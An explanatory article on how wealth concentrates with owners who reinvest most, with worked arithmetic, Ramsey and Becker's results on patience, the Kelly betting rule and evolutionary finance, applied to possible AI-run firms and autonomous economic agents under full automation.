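# Selection for reinvestment among AI-run firms and autonomous economic agents

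## The argument and the arithmetic behind it

Selection for reinvestment is the tendency of wealth to collect with owners who put most of their earnings back into productive assets. If two owners start with equal fortunes and earn equal returns, but one spends the earnings while the other buys more assets with them, the second owner is richer a year later, earns more, and can buy more again. Over a long enough time, heavy reinvestors should hold most of the wealth and, because owners decide what their money pays for, direct most of what the economy produces. Economists call the wider process market selection, in which the mix of behaviours in an economy changes because owners who behave in some ways gain wealth faster than others, whether or not anyone intends the change.

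The argument applies to any actor that earns income from what it owns. A family with rental houses can live on the rent or buy another house. A firm can pay its profit out as dividends or build a second plant, and a state can spend the income of a public fund on pensions or leave it in the fund. An AI agent that sold its work and controlled the proceeds could rent more computing power and run more copies of itself. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a 2026 podcast, Patel argued that selection among AI agents, and among firms with AI systems inside them, will probably favour the ones that grow. Philip Trammell, an economist and guest on the podcast, added that an owner who always wants more capital will, if rational, save more than others and end up with most of the wealth. These are forecasts, but the arithmetic behind them is correct in any future where its assumptions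 are true.

### Shares and growth rates

Four quantities are enough to state it.

- W denotes an actor's wealth, the value of the productive assets it owns minus its debts.
- r denotes the return on capital, the yearly income per unit of capital after wear and tear. A machine worth 100 that yields 15 a year and loses 5 of its value has a return of 10%.
- s denotes the reinvestment rate, the fraction of its income from capital that an actor adds to its capital instead of consuming it or paying it out. Patient owners tend to choose a higher one.
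- x denotes the wealth share, one actor's wealth divided by the wealth of all actors.

A firm's assets also count as its shareholders' wealth, so a list of wealth shares must include either firms or their shareholders. Including both would count the same assets twice.

Now take an actor i. It earns r<sub>i</sub>W<sub>i</sub> in a year and reinvests the fraction s<sub>i</sub> of that, so its wealth grows at the rate

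g<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub> × r<sub>i</sub>.

The wealth of all actors together grows at the average of these rates, with each actor's rate weighted by its share:

ḡ = x<sub>1</sub>g<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>g<sub>2</sub> + …

A share is a quotient, and a quotient grows at the rate of its numerator minus the rate of its denominator. Hence

growth rate of x<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub> − ḡ.

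An actor's share of total wealth rises exactly when its wealth grows faster than the wealth-weighted average. Biologists use an equation of the same form, the replicator equation, to describe how a trait spreads through a population, with number of offspring in place of wealth growth.

Growth depends only on the product of s and r, so an owner who reinvests half of an 18% return grows as fast as one who reinvests 90% of a 10% return. Since s cannot exceed one for long, no actor can keep growing faster than its rate of return unless it receives money from elsewhere, such as wages, gifts or new investors. The equation leaves out such money, which matters a good deal in an economy where most people live on wages.

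The economist Thomas Piketty expresses the same relation as a break-even point in *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (2016). He notes that a family keeps pace with an economy growing at rate g if it reinvests the fraction g/r of its capital income. With a return r of 5% and growth g of 1%, the fraction is 20%, and the family can consume the other 80%. If it reinvested 30%, its wealth would grow half a percentage point a year faster than the economy, and its share would double in about 140 years. The same relation applies to countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of the United States, whose output is about eight times that of the United Kingdom and would remain so if both economies grew at the same exponential rate.

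### A worked example

Suppose that one actor, the saver, holds 1% of all wealth and reinvests 90% of its income. Everyone else reinvests 50%, and everyone earns a 10% return on wealth. The saver's wealth then grows at 9% a year and everyone else's at 5%. At the start, total wealth grows at 5.04% a year, so the saver's share grows at just under 4% a year. When the saver holds half of all wealth, total wealth grows at 7% a year, so the saver's share grows at only 2% a year.

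The ratio of the saver's wealth to that of the rest is easier to follow, because it grows at a constant 4%, the difference between 9% and 5%. It begins at 1/99 and has to reach 1. With continuous reinvestment,

time to reach half = ln 99 ÷ 0.04 = 4.595 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 115 years.

At a return of 100% the two growth rates are 90% and 50%, the gap is ten times as wide, and the time falls to about 11.5 years. (If owners reinvest only once a year, the figures are about 123 and 19 years.) For any starting share x<sub>0</sub> the formula is

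t = ln[(1 − x<sub>0</sub>) ÷ x<sub>0</sub>] ÷ [r × (s<sub>saver</sub> − s<sub>rest</sub>)].

| Years at a 10% return | Years at a 100% return | Saver's share | Wealth of the rest (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 5 | 7% | 12 |
| 100 | 10 | 36% | 150 |
| 115 | 11.5 | 50% | 310 |
| 150 | 15 | 80% | 1,800 |
| 200 | 20 | 97% | 22,000 |

The starting share has a limited effect because the time needed depends on its logarithm. A saver that began with a millionth of all wealth instead of 1%, ten thousand times less, would need 345 years at a 10% return, three times as long. The gap in reinvestment rates matters much more. A saver that began with 1% but reinvested 60% instead of 90% would need about 460 years.

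The saver also gains control over output, more over investment than over consumption. When it holds half of all wealth, it pays for 64% of new investment but only 17% of consumption. Its presence also shifts the economy's output away from consumption and toward investment.

The argument concerns shares, and a group's share can fall while its wealth grows. In the last column of the table, the share of the rest falls from 99% to 50% while their wealth multiplies about 310 times, and the saver takes nothing from them. Trammell also distinguishes an owner's place in the distribution from the owner's absolute budget in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. A smaller share is still a disadvantage where a good is in fixed supply, such as beachfront land or perhaps elected office, because the richer bidder gets it.

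### Diminishing returns and full automation

In the example, total wealth grows roughly 620-fold in 115 years while the return stays at 10%. An economy that depends on human workers could hardly achieve this, because capital has diminishing returns. When the other inputs stay the same, each additional unit of capital adds less output than the one before. A baker can bake more bread with a second oven, but a tenth would sit unused without more workers to run it.

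A standard textbook formula, in which output is proportional to K<sup>1/3</sup>L<sup>2/3</sup>, where K is capital and L is labour, gives a sense of the size of the effect. Doubling capital with the same workforce raises output by only 26%, so the yield of each unit of capital falls by 37%. The machine that yielded 15 a year now yields 9.4. It still loses 5 to wear and tear, so its return drops from 10% to 4.4%.

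A lower return slows the growth of the saver's share, because the gap in growth rates is r times the gap in reinvestment rates. If the return falls to zero, the share stops growing. For example, if capital can multiply only tenfold before its return reaches zero, the saver's share levels off at about 6%. Actual economies have avoided this because technical progress has made workers more productive, which creates a use for more capital. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts the pace of this progress in the developed world at around 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. That is enough to keep returns positive, but far too little for a 620-fold expansion in 115 years.

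Full automation might remove the limit. The term means a state in which machines can do all the work needed to produce output and more machines; people may still work, but production no longer depends on them. Trammell and Korinek begin from the extreme case

Y = AK + BL,

in which output Y is the sum of what machines produce and what people produce. In this formula A has a plain meaning, the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. It does not fall as K grows, because the machines do not have to wait for human hands. If a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, the return is A − d, and an owner who reinvests the fraction s of that net income grows at s(A − d) for as long as A holds. A return of 100% then means that each machine, after wear and tear, pays for one more machine a year. Labour's share of income, BL ÷ (AK + BL), shrinks towards zero as K rises, even if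 the wage stays where it was.

The change makes labour something an owner can accumulate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) treats the stock of labour as growing through investment, as the stock of capital does. The central quantity is the cost of building an AI system that can flexibly substitute for one worker. If that cost is low enough, an owner can use reinvested profit to buy both equipment and the labour to operate it.

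Part of the money for new machines has so far come from people who save out of their wages, and automation may cut those wages. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "breakaway" as the point at which saving from the income of physical capital and artificial labour covers all the investment that further automation requires. Before that point, fast automation can reduce the saving that funds it. After it, a shift of income from workers to machine owners can strengthen the process even where the latest step of automation lowers total output, because in their model the process then depends on machine owners' saving. The result is a theorem about an economy with a fixed saving rate for each kind of income. It assumes that real machine owners would save as much as those in the model, and the selection argument has to make a similar assumption.

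Constant returns are also a fragile assumption. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that if returns to capital are even slightly weaker, diminishing returns eventually come back. This is mathematically correct. Trammell and Korinek show how much it might matter in practice by adding land in fixed supply that receives 5% of income. Growth then depends on technical progress again, but each percentage point of progress produces 20 points of growth, compared with 1.5 points when capital receives a third of income and labour the rest. With such a small land share, a saver would notice little difference for a long time.

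### What has to hold

The share equation is true by definition, but using it to predict who will own most wealth requires five further conditions, each of which has often failed.

1. Saving habits persist. The saver must stay a saver, and so must its heirs or later managers. Piketty describes families whose behaviour and luck keep changing: some have many children and split the estate, some go bankrupt, some spend the capital itself. In models of that kind inequality settles at a finite level. His simulations suggest that raising the gap between r and g from 2 to 3 percentage points corresponds to a rise in the top 1%'s share of wealth from 20–30% to 50–60%, which is a large effect but still leaves fortunes turning over. A permanent difference in s has no such ceiling. On Patel's podcast the economist Alex Imas doubted that people want wealth for its own sake, and pointed to industrialists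 who ended by building libraries. Trammell replied that exceptions exist today and existed in the past, and that what stopped them was dissipation, through heirs who squandered the money and foundations that spent it.

2. High savers earn returns as good as others'. A saver who reinvests 90% but earns less than about 5.6% loses ground to people who reinvest half of 10%. Caution can have this effect, and so can missing the few investments that produce most of the growth. Patel offers this as one reason why the Rockefellers do not own everything: before index funds, their heirs had no easy way to hold a slice of the whole economy. The opposite case, in which returns rise with size, favours whoever is largest. Forethought considers it for countries after AI has automated mental and physical work, and finds that an early lead would widen even if all countries followed the same growth equation,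 unless laggards caught up through trade or by copying the leader's technology.

3. Property is secure. Theft, war and taxes all subtract from the growth rate. In the example, a yearly wealth tax of 4% that fell on the saver alone would freeze its share at 1%, whereas the same tax on everybody would leave the gap, and the 115 years, as they were. An AI agent would first need some way to hold property at all.

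4. Returns hold up as capital grows. A fall that hits all owners equally does not hand the advantage to low savers, but it slows the saver down and, if the return reaches zero, stops it.

5. Enough time passes. At a 10% return the saver's 115 years outlast any one owner, and a single careless heir can undo the work of three generations. At a 100% return the same climb takes less time than many children spend at school, and far fewer heirs, wars and bad investments fit into it.

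## Why the most patient owner ends up with the capital

The arithmetic so far takes each owner's reinvestment rate as given, whatever the return. Economists usually derive saving from an owner's preferences, above all from patience. They measure patience by the discount rate, ρ, which is how much less an owner values a benefit for each year of delay. At a discount rate of 3%, a benefit loses half its present value if it comes 23 years later and 95% if it comes a century later. At 0.7%, it loses only about half over a century.

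Benefit here means enjoyment (which economists call utility), not money. Anyone who can lend at 5% must value £100 now and £105 in a year equally, however impatient they are, because they can exchange one for the other. Patience affects how much they choose to lend.

### Ramsey's conjecture

The theory begins with Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), which is about how much of its income a nation should save. Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyment less than earlier enjoyment, so most of the paper does not discount the future. But on the last two pages he considered what would happen in a society whose families do discount it, some more than others.

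Ramsey treated each family as if it lived forever, with one discount rate for all its generations. A family whose discount rate is below the return on capital gains by waiting, so it saves and its consumption rises over time until it reaches "bliss", which Ramsey assumed happens at some finite income beyond which the family can enjoy nothing further. If the discount rate is above the return, the family consumes too much to keep its capital, so it sells what it owns and then borrows until the interest leaves it barely enough to live on. Once the economy has settled down, every family is in one of these two states, with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

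Ramsey's assumption of bliss affects how many families can end up with the capital. A family that reaches bliss is satisfied and stops accumulating, so many patient families can end up there. If nobody is ever satisfied, the most patient family keeps saving after the others would have stopped. Its saving lowers the return on capital, which leads the next most patient family to sell capital instead of buying it. Most later work drops bliss, and the version without it applies to the owner Trammell described, who always wants more capital.

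### Becker's economy

*On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) proved Ramsey's conjecture half a century after Ramsey made it. The model has a fixed number of households that live forever and correctly foresee future wages and returns. Firms hire the households' labour and rent their capital. Capital has diminishing returns, so the return r falls as the total stock of capital rises. Each household has its own discount rate and may sell all its capital but may not borrow.

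Becker looked for a steady state, in which every household's capital and consumption stay constant. *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) sets out the reasoning in full.

1. Suppose a household consumes one unit less today, invests it, and consumes the proceeds, 1 + r, a year later. Its consumption is otherwise level, so an extra unit is worth the same in both years apart from discounting. The household therefore gains if r is higher than its discount rate. It would start to save, and the economy would not be in a steady state. So no household's discount rate can be below r.

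2. The opposite trade is to consume one unit more today and 1 + r less a year later. A household gains from it if r is lower than its discount rate, and any household with capital to sell can carry it out. So a household that owns capital stays put only if its discount rate equals r exactly.

3. Somebody has to own the capital. The owner's discount rate equals r, by step 2, and nobody's is lower, by step 1. The owner is therefore the most patient household, and the return has settled at that household's discount rate. All the others would like to consume more now, but they have nothing left to sell, so they own nothing and live on their wages.

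The size of the difference in patience does not matter. A household that discounts at 3.1% ends up with as little capital as one that discounts at 10%, if another household discounts at 3%.

As long as production needs workers, a household that owns all the capital still receives well under half of what the economy produces. In a textbook economy, suppose capital receives a third of output and labour the rest, 5% of capital wears out each year, and the most patient household discounts at 3%. Capital then accumulates until it yields 8% before wear and tear, when the stock is worth about 4.2 years of output. Wages take two-thirds of output and replacing worn-out capital takes about a fifth, which leaves the owner about an eighth of output to consume, on top of its own wage.

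The winner has also stopped growing. Once the return has fallen to its discount rate, it has no reason to add to its capital, so its reinvestment rate is zero. It came to own everything by reinvesting heavily, but in this model it does that only while the return is high.

The ban on borrowing protects impatient households. Mitra and Sorger report a 1982 result by the economist Truman Bewley for an economy in which households can borrow freely against future income. The impatient households in that economy eventually consume nothing, because they have already spent their future wages.

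### Getting to the steady state

Becker's theorem describes a state in which the economy would stay, but it does not show that an economy starting elsewhere would get there. Mitra and Sorger proved that it would if time is continuous, as in Ramsey's paper. There is only one steady state with any capital, and the economy approaches it from every starting distribution of wealth. Even if the most patient household starts with no capital, it saves out of its wages and owns the entire stock after some finite time. Total capital, wages and the return may take longer to settle, and Mitra and Sorger proved only that these converge to their final values.

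Part of the proof shows why an impatient household cannot hold on to its capital indefinitely. An owner who plans well saves until one more unit saved is worth as much to it as one more unit consumed. If an impatient household did this and still kept its capital forever, its consumption would fall, at least relative to the most patient household's, and the gap would compound at the difference between their discount rates. Its consumption would eventually sink towards zero. But the household also earns a wage, which never falls below some positive level. It would end up consuming less than its wage forever while holding capital it never used, and it could do better by consuming both. Its capital must therefore run out.

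"Finite time" can still be a long time. Suppose the return in the numerical example above has already reached 3%, and a household has an average holding of capital, worth 6.25 years of its wages. If it discounts at 4% and has an aversion to uneven consumption of 1 (a measure explained below), its best plan is to start by consuming 48% more than its wage and let consumption fall by 1% a year. It runs out of capital after about 39 years. A household that discounts at 3.1% also runs out, but only after about 205 years. A small difference in patience therefore produces the predicted outcome only if nothing disturbs the process for many generations.

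The theorem fails when time is divided into periods and households make one decision in each. Mitra and Sorger review three decades of work on this version. The one general result is that each impatient household's capital repeatedly returns to zero, which leaves open what it does in between. Becker and others constructed economies that cycle forever or move chaotically, even though the most patient household owns everything. In an example by Michael Stern, impatient households' holdings do not converge to zero, and in another example the most patient household's capital repeatedly falls to zero.

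The counterexamples depend on how capital and labour combine. If they are poor substitutes, an increase in capital can lower the return so much that the total income of capital falls. In continuous time the stock changes gradually and the return adjusts with it, but when time moves in steps the stock can overshoot. Wages and returns then swing from one period to the next, which gives even an impatient household a reason to save in good periods for bad ones. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* lists several conditions that prevent this, including that capital income rises whenever capital does and that firms pay wages at the start of the period. The textbook formula satisfies the first condition because capital always receives a third of output. The counterexamples are mathematically sound, but they seem a weak reason to doubt the conjecture for ordinary economies.

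Borissov and Pakhnin (2016), in *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources*, found a related result for a growing economy with steady technical progress and a privately owned stock of an exhaustible resource such as oil. In the long run, only the most patient people receive any income from capital or from the resource. Their patience also determines how fast the whole economy grows, because patient owners extract the resource more slowly. This supports the claim in the selection argument that whoever ends up with the assets also sets the growth rate for everyone else. When the public owns the resource and votes on extraction, the voter with the median discount rate, rather than the most patient people, determines how fast it is extracted.

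### When the return stays constant

In Becker's economy, the return on capital falls until only one household is willing to hold capital. Under full automation, the return might stay constant instead. Who gains would then depend on how fast each owner chose to grow its capital.

Which owner ends up with the capital depends on both patience and aversion to uneven consumption, θ, which measures how strongly an owner resists consuming less now in order to consume more later. Doubling an owner's consumption halves the value of one more unit to it if θ is 1, and cuts that value to a quarter if θ is 2. An owner with a high θ who expects to be rich later therefore sees little reason to consume less today in order to be richer still.

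Consider an owner who lives entirely on capital and whose consumption grows at a rate g. An extra unit of consumption loses value to this owner at the rate ρ because it comes later, and at the rate θg because the owner is richer by then. In return for waiting, the owner earns r. Under the best plan the gain from waiting equals the loss, so that

r = ρ + θg, and therefore g = (r − ρ) ÷ θ.

Economists call the first equation the Ramsey rule. Wealth must grow at the same rate as consumption. If it grew more slowly it would run out, and if it grew faster the owner would pile up capital without ever enjoying it. Since wealth grows at s × r, the reinvestment rate is

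s = (r − ρ) ÷ (θr).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) derives both formulas for a whole nation, but they also apply to a single owner that faces a fixed return. If an owner with ρ of 2% and θ of 1 earns a 10% return, it reinvests 80% of its income and its capital grows at 8% a year. With θ of 2, it reinvests 40% and its capital grows at 4%. For an owner that also earns wages, the growth formula describes the sum of its capital and the present value of its future wages.

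The formulas give a best plan only if ρ is greater than (1 − θ) × r. For an owner with θ of 0.5 and ρ of 2% that earns 20%, they give a growth rate of 36% a year, which is more than the owner earns. Such an owner always prefers to postpone consumption further, so no plan is best. The formulas also don't apply to an owner that simply wants as much capital as possible. It reinvests everything and grows at r.

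### Patience and willingness to postpone

Under the growth formula, a higher return no longer shortens the saver's climb in the worked example. Suppose the saver and the rest both have θ of 1, but the saver discounts at 1% and the rest at 5%. At a return of 10%, they choose to reinvest 90% and 50%, the rates used in that example, and the saver climbs from 1% of all wealth to half in 115 years. With those rates fixed, raising the return to 100% cut the time to 11.5 years. But owners who choose their rates reinvest 99% and 95% at that return, because even the impatient ones find it worth waiting. Their wealth then grows at 99% and 95% a year, so the gap between their growth rates is still 4 percentage points and the climb still takes 115 years.

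This follows directly from the formula. If two owners have the same θ, the difference between their growth rates is

(ρ<sub>2</sub> − ρ<sub>1</sub>) ÷ θ,

and r has dropped out. However fast the economy grows, a difference in patience moves wealth from one to the other at the same speed.

The effect of a difference in θ, by contrast, grows with the return. Take two owners who both discount at 2%, one with θ of 1 and the other with θ of 2. At a return of 5%, they grow at 3% and 1.5%. At a return of 20%, they grow at 18% and 9%, so the gap between their growth rates is six times as wide. The table shows how long the faster-growing owner would take to go from 1% of all wealth to half in each case.

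| Return | Growth with ρ of 1% and 5% (θ = 1) | Years to half | Growth with θ of 1 and 2 (ρ = 2%) | Years to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% and 0% | 115 | 3% and 1.5% | 306 |
| 10% | 9% and 5% | 115 | 8% and 4% | 115 |
| 20% | 19% and 15% | 115 | 18% and 9% | 51 |
| 100% | 99% and 95% | 115 | 98% and 49% | 9 |

Rapid growth thus rewards willingness to postpone consumption more than it rewards patience alone. As r rises, ρ becomes small relative to it and the reinvestment rate approaches 1 ÷ θ. High returns would therefore speed up selection if owners differ in θ, or if they save out of habit or under a fixed rule, but not if they differ only in patience and adjust their saving to the return.

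The ranking of investors can also change with the rate of return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the values that three economists used for society as a whole in their work on climate change. William Cline chose θ of 1.5 and a discount rate of zero, William Nordhaus θ of 1 and 3%, and Nicholas Stern θ of 1 and 0.1%. They meant these as ethical judgments about future generations, but three investors could follow the same values. At a return of 5%, the Stern investor grows at 4.9% a year, the Cline investor at 3.3% and the Nordhaus investor at 2%. At a return of 20%, the Stern investor still leads with 19.9%, but the Nordhaus investor now grows at 17% and the Cline investor at 13.3%. The Cline investor, who doesn't discount the future, grows more slowly than the Nordhaus investor whenever the return is above 9%.

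Something similar happens at ordinary rates of growth. In an economy that grows steadily at a rate g, an owner keeps pace only if it earns at least ρ + θg. Competition pushes the return down to the lowest ρ + θg among the owners, and the rest lose ground. When g is zero, θ has no effect and the most patient owner wins, as in Becker's model. At 2% growth, roughly the pace of rich countries, an owner with ρ of 1% and θ of 2 needs a return of 5%, while a less patient owner with ρ of 2% and θ of 1 needs only 4%, so the less patient owner ends up with the capital. Borissov and Pakhnin could rank owners by patience alone because everyone in their model has θ of 1.

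"The most patient owner wins" is therefore shorthand. It is exactly true in an economy without growth, or among owners who differ only in patience. This analysis also leaves out uncertainty. In most models θ also measures aversion to risk, which has its own effects on who survives when outcomes are uncertain.

### Exceptions in the theory

No known economy looks like Becker's steady state. Many people who are not especially patient own a house or a pension. Actual economies may still be moving toward that state, or the model may leave out something that stops the process.

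The most patient owner might not end up with all the capital if people become less patient as they grow richer. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, describe a model of this kind that Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey published in 1984. In the model, people discount the future more heavily as their prospects improve. The rich therefore run down their fortunes while the poor build theirs up, until people with the same preferences have the same wealth. Andolfatto and Redekop object that, in practice, people who have accumulated wealth show no tendency to accumulate less as they grow richer.

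Where the return stays constant, the exception also holds only if every owner, including the largest, becomes less patient as its wealth grows. An owner's wealth stops growing once its discount rate has risen to r, but a single competitor whose discount rate stays below r keeps growing and in time holds nearly all the wealth.

Andolfatto and Redekop prefer a simpler explanation, that patient people die. In their model every owner has the same chance of dying each year. An heir takes over the fortune but draws a new level of patience at random, so the heirs of very patient people are on average less patient than their parents. Patient people are richer on average, but nobody ends up with everything. The model does not prove that this causes actual inequality, since they believe they could fit any distribution of wealth by adjusting the distribution of patience. Per Krusell and Anthony Smith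 also adjusted patience in a 1998 model, using three degrees of it to try to match wealth inequality in the United States (Attanasio, 2015, *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*).

Mortality affects saving as well as inheritance. The owners in Andolfatto and Redekop's model do not plan for their heirs, so a 2% yearly chance of death has about the same effect as adding 2 percentage points to the discount rate. An owner with a discount rate of 1% saves roughly like an immortal one with a discount rate of 3%. This suggests that the exception would not protect mortal people from an owner that never dies and keeps its preferences, because that owner would be effectively more patient than they are even if it valued the future no more than they do.

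New arrivals can also keep ownership spread out. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) model a population that grows as people who live forever enter the economy with no wealth, and existing owners set nothing aside for them. They prove that when capital and labour can replace each other easily enough, the economy has a single long-run equilibrium per head. In it, either the most patient people own all the capital, as Ramsey conjectured, or less patient people own some too.

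The growth formula suggests that this happens because newcomers bring no capital, so the stock can keep up with the population only if people add to their holdings after they arrive. The most patient will do so only if the return stays above their discount rate. Anyone else whose discount rate is below the return then has a reason to accumulate too. If there is no one else like that, the most patient still end up with the capital, as in Ramsey's outcome.

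Bouché and Pakhnin also show that public debt, a subsidy to capital and, more surprisingly, a tax on wages can each move an economy from Ramsey's outcome to the mixed one. In the mixed equilibrium, less patient people own something, but their share may still be small.

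## Which attitudes to risk competition rewards

So far, every owner has known in advance what its capital would earn. In practice, some investments fail, and even an owner who reinvests all its income has to decide how much to risk at once. It grows slowly if it risks too little, but its losses undo its gains if it risks too much.

### The Kelly rule

Suppose an owner can bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The odds are even, so a win adds the stake to its wealth and a loss subtracts it. The owner bets many times and always stakes the same fraction f of what it has at that moment. Each win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. Over many bets it wins close to 60% of the time, so its wealth grows per bet at a rate of about

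G(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f).

G is highest where a slightly larger stake adds as much growth through wins as it removes through losses. This happens when 0.6 ÷ (1 + f) = 0.4 ÷ (1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. The owner's wealth therefore grows fastest, by about 2% a bet, when the owner stakes 20% of it each time. John Kelly published the general rule in 1956, which is to choose the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth.

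| Stake | Long-run growth per bet | Average wealth after 100 bets (start = 1) | Median wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 51 | 7.5 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 2,200 | 0.8 |
| 100% | ruin | 83 million | 0 |

Staking half the Kelly amount still gives three-quarters of the growth that the full amount gives, but staking twice the Kelly amount gives none. An owner who stakes 40% has 84% of its money left after one win and one loss (1.4 × 0.6), and it doesn't win quite often enough to make up for that loss.

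Average wealth nevertheless keeps rising with the stake, because a few very lucky outcomes dominate the average. Blume (2011), in *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets*, gives an example of 50 bets, each with a two-thirds chance of winning. A gambler who stakes everything each time multiplies expected wealth by 1.77 million, but has less than two chances in a billion of ending with any money. Staking one-third of wealth each time, the Kelly stake, typically multiplies wealth by 17.

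An owner that wants as much capital as possible will soon be ruined if it maximizes its expected capital, because it will stake everything on every favourable bet. To last, it has to care about the growth rate of its capital, or at least act as if it did.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson objected for decades to the Kelly rule as advice. He argued that investors should maximize their own utility, and that the rule does this only for investors whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth.

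These are the investors with θ of 1, if θ measures aversion to risk as well as to uneven consumption. On the 60% coin, an investor with θ of 2 prefers to stake about 10%. One with θ of 0.5 prefers to stake 38%, and at that stake it has almost no long-run growth. Each bet multiplies expected utility by a separate factor, so these stakes don't depend on how many bets remain. A cautious investor therefore has no reason to switch to the Kelly rule just because its horizon is long.

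The Kelly rule is risky even over a long horizon. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) accepts Samuelson's points as theoretically correct, although he recommends the rule for many uses. He reports a simulation of 700 successive bets, repeated 1,000 times, in which every bet returned 1.14 on average for each 1 staked. Kelly bettors who began with 1,000 ended with a median of 17,269 and a mean of 48,135, but one of them fell to 18. Bettors who staked half as much had a lower median of 8,043, but 954 of them finished ahead, compared with 870 of the Kelly bettors.

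Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé (2008), in *Evolutionary Finance*, reply that Samuelson's criticism is correct but concerns advice, whereas Kelly's result can also describe what happens in a market. Wealth concentrates with the investors whose wealth grows fastest, whether or not they wanted rapid growth. The investor with θ of 2 is right to stake 10% given its preferences, but its wealth grows more slowly than a Kelly investor's.

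The reply is sound, but it implies slow change. The cautious investor's wealth grows about half a percentage point less per bet, so a Kelly investor who starts with 1% of the total wealth would typically need about 900 bets to hold half of it. After 100 bets, the Kelly investor would still have gained less than the cautious one in about three cases out of ten. The comparison may be relevant to real people, since Samuelson suggested in his letters to Ziemba that half the Kelly stake fits their behaviour better than the full stake.

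The reply also assumes that both investors save equally. If the Kelly investor consumes an extra 1% of its wealth between bets, it falls behind.

### Markets in which investors set the prices

The odds in a financial market are prices, and a successful investor's purchases change them, whereas a casino's odds stay the same however rich a gambler becomes. Evolutionary finance studies this process by treating each investment strategy somewhat like a species and examining which strategies gain wealth and which lose it.

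Lawrence Blume and David Easley started much of this work in 1992 with a model in which each asset pays out in only one state of the world. In the coin example, one asset would pay on heads and another on tails. An investor who puts 60% of its wealth in heads and 40% in tails, at even odds, ends the round with 1.2 or 0.8 times its starting wealth, the same as if it had staked 20% on heads. The Kelly rule here is to divide wealth among the assets in proportion to their true probabilities, whatever they cost.

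Prices also drop out of any comparison between two investors, because both pay the same ones. If a second investor splits its wealth evenly, the first gains on it at a rate of

0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 2% a round.

Suppose the Kelly investor starts with 1% of the wealth and everyone else splits their money evenly between heads and tails. The Kelly investor would typically own half the wealth after about 230 rounds. As it grows, its purchases push the price of heads from 50% of the total towards 60%. Once it owns nearly everything, the assets are priced correctly and it can't gain any more, but anyone who invests differently continues to lose.

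Blume and Easley's result includes saving. If an investor keeps the fraction δ of its wealth each round and consumes the rest, its survival depends on

ln δ − (the growth it loses by departing from the true probabilities).

The investor with the highest value wins. A 2% loss from bad investments therefore matters exactly as much as 2% of extra consumption.

Actual assets pay out in many different circumstances, and nobody can insure against all of them. *Evolutionary Stability of Portfolio Rules in Incomplete Markets* (Hens and Schenk-Hoppé, 2003) extends the theory to such markets. Its rule is to divide wealth among assets according to the share of total payoffs each is expected to provide. If land is expected to provide 30% of all payoffs, 30% of the portfolio goes into land. In *Dreamtime Finance*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson called this rule close to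 the plan that "would win an evolutionary competition".

Hens and Schenk-Hoppé proved that existing investors can prevent every newcomer from gaining market share only if they follow this rule. If they do, each asset's price is proportional to its expected payoff, and every portfolio has the same expected return. A newcomer whose portfolio pays out differently earns a return that averages 1 relative to theirs but varies, and the variation alone reduces its share. For example, relative returns of 1.5 and then 0.5 average 1 but leave the newcomer with 75% of its original share. If the existing investors follow any other rule, some assets are underpriced, and a newcomer that buys more of them gains share.

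The proof assumes that everyone saves at the same rate and that assets last for only one period, like betting slips. Evstigneev and colleagues describe a similar result for assets that last longer, such as shares. It holds for any starting distribution of wealth, but only if payoffs do not depend on the past and every investor divides its money among assets in fixed proportions. They also warn that, with these assets, what they call the Kelly rule does not always give the fastest expected growth, because asset prices change over time.

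Hens and Schenk-Hoppé also show that an investor who buys a slice of the entire market keeps a constant share of total wealth. Such an investor can't take over the market but can't be driven out of it either, because their portfolio comes to resemble the winner's. An index fund gives its owners this protection as long as they consume no more of their wealth than other investors do.

#### Simulated investors

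The theorems assume that somebody already follows the winning rule. *On the Evolution of Investment Strategies and the Kelly Rule* (Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé, 2007) tested whether the rule could emerge among investors not programmed with it. As Evstigneev and colleagues describe the design, up to 2,000 short computer programs each divided their money among the assets. Twenty times per period, the simulation drew four programs at random and replaced the two poorest with copies of the two richest. Some copies mutated or exchanged instructions, and the simulation kept adding random new programs.

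Market prices and the wealthiest program both converged on the Kelly rule, whether or not the assets could insure against every outcome and whether or not the probability of each outcome depended on the previous period. When the programs' only input was the current state of the world, convergence was fairly smooth, although many poor strategies survived. When the programs also received past prices, prices fluctuated more, and almost all the successful programs put part of their money into a portfolio close to the whole market, which protected them against severe losses.

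The simulation shows that competition can arrive at the rule even if no investor understands it. But the runs that Evstigneev and colleagues present last 250,000 periods, or about a thousand years if each period is a trading day, so they don't show that real markets have had enough time to do the same.

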